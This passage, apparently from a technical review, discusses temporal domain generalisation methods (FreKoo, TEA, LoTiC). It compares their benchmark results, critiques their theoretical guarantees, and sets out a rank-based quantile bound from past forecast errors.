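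Methods that look for one invariant representation across all domains did poorly on some of these sequences. Invariant risk minimisation reached 27.0% accuracy on RMNIST, less than half that of plain training. Pham and colleagues argue that such methods rely implicitly on a new domain resembling a mixture of the old ones, but a sequence can move far outside that mixture. *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations* (2024) also cites extensive evidence that invariant learning may not suit changing environments.

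### Forecasting a model's parameters

FreKoo, the method of Yu and colleagues, forecasts the parameters of the next model directly:

1. Fit a model to each training domain, which gives a sequence of parameter vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split each parameter's path into oscillations of different frequencies, and separate the strongest from the rest.
3. Encode the strong part in new coordinates, multiply it by a learned matrix $A$ and carry the result forward as the forecast.
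4. Keep the latest value of the weak part, after penalising abrupt changes in it during training.
5. Decode the sum of the two parts into the parameters of the next model.

Yu and colleagues call the strong part "low-frequency" and treat the rest as noise. Because they separate the two by strength, the forecast also includes any strong high-frequency oscillation.

Step 3 relies on Koopman theory, which represents non-linear change as linear change in suitable coordinates. In the disc example, the coordinates are the cosine and sine of the arrow's angle $a_t$. Each step multiplies them by the same matrix:

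$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos a_{t+1}\\ \sin a_{t+1}\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos 18° & -\sin 18°\\ \sin 18° & \cos 18°\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos a_t\\ \sin a_t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The main theorem bounds how much worse the forecast model is than the best possible model for the next domain:

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; L\,(\mathcal E_{\text{low}} + \mathcal E_{\text{high}}) + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

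$L$ limits how much the risk changes when the encoded parameters change. $\mathcal E_{\text{low}}$ and $\mathcal E_{\text{high}}$ are the forecast errors in the strong and weak parts, measured against the best parameters for the next domain, and $n$ is the number of samples in that unseen domain. The last term is unnecessary, because the first few lines of the proof already bound the excess risk by the forecast errors alone, for any guess at the parameters. The theorem therefore shows that a small forecast error gives a small excess risk, but evidence that the forecast error is small has to come from elsewhere.

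A stability lemma is supposed to supply it for $\mathcal E_{\text{low}}$. If the latest encoded state has an error $e$, the error after $h$ steps is $A^he$, which shrinks exponentially if all eigenvalues of $A$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value. But a system with such eigenvalues settles to a fixed point. A lasting rotation has eigenvalues of absolute value exactly 1, so its errors never shrink. A steady linear trend is worse, because an error in its slope increases the total error with every step.

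The lemma also treats the learned matrix as the true law of change. Suppose the learner's matrix turns the arrow by 17° per step when the true rotation is 18°. Even if the initial estimate is perfect, the predicted arrow is 10° off after ten steps and the classifier mislabels 5.6% of the points, but the lemma gives an error of zero at every horizon. For $\mathcal E_{\text{high}}$ there is no bound, only a proof that the smoothing penalty is equivalent to assuming that the weak part follows a random walk.

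*FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed time steps with continuous time, so domains can arrive at irregular intervals. Each component of the path has a complex eigenvalue $\lambda$ that sets its frequency and its rate of growth or decay. The paper's analysis includes errors in the estimated eigenvalues. For a single component, a small eigenvalue error $\eta$ changes the forecast $e^{\lambda h}$ at horizon $h$ by roughly $\eta h e^{\lambda h}$, so even for a pure oscillation the error grows in proportion to $h$.

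The original FreKoo had the lowest error on six of seven datasets. The table shows six of those seven datasets. The last two rows give mean absolute errors, and the others give percentages of wrong labels.

| Dataset | Training domains | Pooled training | Latest domain only | FreKoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating 2-Moons | 9 | 22.4 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| Rotated digits | 4 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 6.9 |
| Electricity demand | 29 | 23.0 | 25.8 | 9.2 |
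| Popularity of online news | 5 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 32.3 |
| House prices | 6 | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Appliance energy use | 8 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Without the matrix $A$, FreKoo's error on 2-Moons rises to 15.3%, close to that of training on the latest domain, so the gain there clearly comes from extrapolation. On the news data, where the drift is slight, pooled training did better than five of the six earlier temporal methods compared.

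Each dataset has a single test domain. Yu and colleagues repeated the training five times, so their standard deviations measure how much results vary between training runs, not between possible futures.

### Averaging past models

Forecasting every parameter takes a lot of compute for large networks. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, forecast only how to mix existing models. Their method, TEA, trains a base model on all domains, then fine-tunes it on one domain at a time, from the latest to the earliest, to produce one "expert" per domain. It limits how far the weights can move during fine-tuning. TEA describes each expert's weights with a few coordinates and forecasts the next coordinates with a standard time-series model. It then averages the experts' weights, with experts closer to the forecast counting for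 more.

If expert $i$ has weight $\alpha_i$ in the average, the expected squared error on the future domain is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{\text{future}}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i b_i\Big)^2 + \sum_i \alpha_i^2 v_i + \sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_i\alpha_j c_{ij}\Big],$$

where $b_i$ is the expert's bias on future data, $v_i$ its variance between training runs and $c_{ij}$ the covariance between two experts. A remainder term grows with the distance between the experts' weights. Equal weights reduce the variance, and concentrating on the most suitable experts reduces the bias. This is the trade-off behind the window of recent domains in another form.

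The decomposition has no failure probability and is not an upper bound that a user could calculate, because the biases $b_i$ depend on labels from the future domain. Liu and colleagues assume that change is smooth, so that an expert near the forecast position has a small bias. They acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee after an abrupt shift.

TEA also can't extrapolate the way FreKoo does. Its weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result always lies between the experts. In the disc example, any such average of the nine arrows points between 0° and 144°, so the error in the tenth domain is at least 10%.

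### Natural change over time

Rotations are easy to extrapolate because the dataset's designers chose a simple rule for them. Liu and colleagues also used four datasets from Wild-Time, a benchmark of natural shifts over time (Yearbook, FMoW satellite images, HuffPost news and scientific papers), as well as rotated digits and two versions of CLEAR. The table gives average accuracy over all future domains. GI and LSSAE are older temporal methods, and "latest expert" is the base model fine-tuned on only the most recent domain.

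| Dataset | Plain training | GI | LSSAE | Latest expert | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5% | 96.4% | 92.1% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 91.0% | 90.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| FMoW | 59.8% | 50.8% | 48.7% | 60.5% | 62.5% |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2% | 71.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 83.2% |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2% | 51.1% | 39.4% | 63.2% | 67.0% |
| HuffPost | 71.5% | 66.3% | not applicable | 71.3% | 72.1% |
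| Scientific papers | 52.4% | 49.2% | not applicable | 54.6% | 55.2% |

Plain training beat both older methods on every dataset except Yearbook. GI requires so much computation that Liu and colleagues applied it only to the final layer on the five larger datasets and skipped its fine-tuning stage, which may explain part of its deficit. But LSSAE did even worse, although they ran it in full.

TEA beat plain training on every dataset, by 3.1 points on average, although the gain on HuffPost was only 0.6 points. To measure how much of the gain came from the order of the domains, Liu and colleagues shuffled the training domains of two datasets, which keeps the benefit of averaging models but removes any pattern over time. On Yearbook, accuracy fell from 95.95% to 95.47%, so time order accounted for only about 0.5 of the 7.5 points gained over plain training. On FMoW, it fell from 62.45% to 60.85%,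 so time order accounted for 1.6 of the 2.7 points. Natural sequences contain some usable pattern, but it helps far less than in rotating 2-Moons.

Medical data may be no easier. Pham and colleagues cite a study of clinical records in which existing domain adaptation and generalisation methods did no better on future patients than plain training.

Newer work extends parameter forecasting to much larger models. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, start from a pretrained network with weights $W$ and use

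$$W(t) = W + B\,F_t\,A,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices that stay the same at all times and $F_t$ is a small square matrix that changes. The method, LoTiC, has to forecast only $F_t$. Cai and colleagues tested it with networks of 66 million to 8 billion parameters, and it ranked first in 14 of 15 settings, including nine of ten with real-world data. After 15 domains of rotating 2-Moons, the largest network was more than 97% accurate on future ones. Fewer numbers to forecast should make the law of change easier to learn, and the results on real data suggest that the older methods failed partly because they had too many.

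### Two laws with the same past

None of these results gives a guarantee for a share of future domains. The theorems for AIRL and FreKoo compare one forecast with one actual future. They treat the sequence of domains as fixed, and the probability $1-\delta$ refers only to the random sampling of examples within domains.

Past domains cannot guarantee that a forecast of the next one is right. Yu and colleagues unintentionally provide an example. They extended rotating 2-Moons to 37 domains in which the rotation runs forward for nine steps, back for nine, and then repeats. The first ten domains are the same as in the standard version and end at 162°, so judging from them alone, the next domain could be at 180° or back at 144°.

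In the disc version, a classifier that continues the rotation has an error of 0% if the rotation continues and 20% if it reverses. A classifier that keeps the latest line has an error of 10% either way. Forecasting therefore gives a lower expected error only if the rotation is more likely to continue than to reverse. Even unlimited data from all ten domains would not be enough to determine that probability.

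Yu and colleagues trained on the first 36 of these domains, which included three turns, and tested on the last, where FreKoo did better than three other temporal methods. But the last domain comes at the end of a backward run, so repeating the latest step would also have predicted it. The first domain after a turn would have been a harder test.

The problem doesn't depend on rotations. If some law $\theta(t)$ fits the domains at times $1, \dots, m$, then so does

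$$\theta(t) + c\,(t-1)(t-2)\cdots(t-m)$$

for every number $c$, because the added product is zero at all past times. At time $m+1$ the two laws differ by $c \cdot m!$, which can be anything.

Only an assumption about which laws are possible can exclude such alternatives. In the theorem of Pham and colleagues, this assumption determines $\Phi_D$. If the class of mechanisms includes both the continuing and the reversing rotation, both fit the ten past domains perfectly, and $\Phi_D$ is large whichever one is true. If the class includes only the true one, $\Phi_D$ is zero. LoTiC rests on the assumption that the best parameters at different times lie on a low-dimensional surface. That makes the law easier to learn but doesn't determine which way the parameters move along the surface. In the disc example, the possible arrows form a one-dimensional circle, and the arrow can still move either way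 round it.

### How many transitions a law needs

Suppose we restrict the laws, for example to a fixed linear rule $z_{t+1} = Az_t$ with $d$ coordinates. $A$ has $d^2$ unknown entries and each observed transition supplies $d$ equations, so we need at least $d$ transitions, even with perfect measurements. Two are enough for the arrow, or one if we already know that it rotates steadily. A rule with 32 coordinates needs at least 32, but the electricity data, the longest sequence in FreKoo's main comparison, have 28 transitions between training domains. More samples per domain would let us measure each transition more precisely but wouldn't increase the number of transitions.

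Real transitions also have a random part. FreKoo's model of change adds a random disturbance at each step, and the disturbance's size has to be learned from past steps. If each transition has a one-in-twenty chance of bringing a major change, such as new record software, ten independent transitions will include no such change with probability 60%. The largest step is equally hard to estimate. By the rank argument, even if the next step is exchangeable with the 28 earlier ones, it can exceed all of them with probability up to 3.4%. A limit on drift inferred from past transitions is therefore only a statistical estimate.

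A guarantee for next year needs many year-to-year transitions that are representative of the next one, just as a guarantee for new hospitals needed many independent hospitals. Following several hospitals at once adds transitions, but they may not be independent. Thirty hospitals followed over five years provide 120 transitions, but a cause that affects the whole country in a given year could have changed only four times.

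### A quantile guarantee from forecast errors

We can still combine time order with the quantile guarantees for exchangeable or independent domains. The construction below does this, but it is not a theorem from any of the works above.

1. Choose a rule that turns the record up to any date into a predictor for the next domain and a forecast $\hat r$ of its risk there.
2. Apply the rule at each past date, using only the data that existed by then.
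3. Once labels from the next domain arrive, measure the predictor's actual risk $R$ and record the forecast error $U = R - \hat r$.
4. Sort the $J$ recorded errors and add the $k$-th smallest, $U_{(k)}$, to the latest forecast.

If the recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, the rank argument gives

$$\Pr\big(R_{\text{next}} \le \hat r_{\text{next}} + U_{(k)}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{J+1}.$$

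As with held-out domains, nine errors are enough for a marginal guarantee of 90%, and 29 are enough for a training-conditional one if the errors are i.i.d. and independent of the record. The training-conditional guarantee covers 90% of the domains that could come next, given everything so far, so the distribution of possible next domains replaces $Q$. If the errors are only mixing, blocking still works but needs more errors, as usual, and the 90% then refers to a typical step.

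As in conformal prediction, the forecasts need not be good. But the user has to fix the rule before looking at the errors, and the next transition has to come from the same population as the past ones.

Take a frozen model whose error rate rises by one percentage point a year on average, with independent normal noise that has a standard deviation of half a point. With such a trend, the largest past risk is useless as a bound. Now forecast each year's risk with a straight line fitted to all previous years. A forecast from $k$ years has an error variance of

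$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{4k+2}{k(k-1)}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Early forecasts are less accurate than late ones, so the raw errors are not exchangeable. But if we divide each error by the square root of the expression in brackets, the results are independent with the same normal distribution, which is a standard fact about linear regression. Eleven years of data give nine such errors. Scaling the largest of them back up for year 12 gives a bound that holds with probability 90% and lies on average 0.9 percentage points above the forecast. An ordinary regression interval is also valid here. The advantage of ranks is that they work with any rule that has exchangeable errors, whatever their distribution.

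The next table shows what existing datasets would support if two domains are set aside to start the forecasts.

| Dataset | Training domains | Forecast errors | Highest guarantee for the next domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Popularity of online news | 5 | 3 | 75% |
| House prices | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Scientific papers | 9 | 7 | 88% |
| FMoW | 13 | 11 | 92% |
| Yearbook | 16 | 14 | 93% |
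| Electricity demand | 29 | 27 | 96% |

None of them reaches the 29 errors needed for the training-conditional guarantee. A more complicated rule, especially a seasonal one, would need more domains to start. The two-week domains in the electricity data together cover little more than a year, so a yearly cycle has hardly begun to repeat.

Exchangeability is also a stronger requirement here than it may seem. In the 37-domain rotation, a rule that repeats the latest step makes 35 forecasts. Its classifier has 20% error in the first domain after each of the three turns and 0% in the other 32. If the pattern continues, the forecast is exactly right in eight steps out of nine, so a bound with no margin holds 89% of the time in the long run. But the bound fails only immediately after a turn, so anyone who has noticed the nine-step cycle can predict when it will fail.
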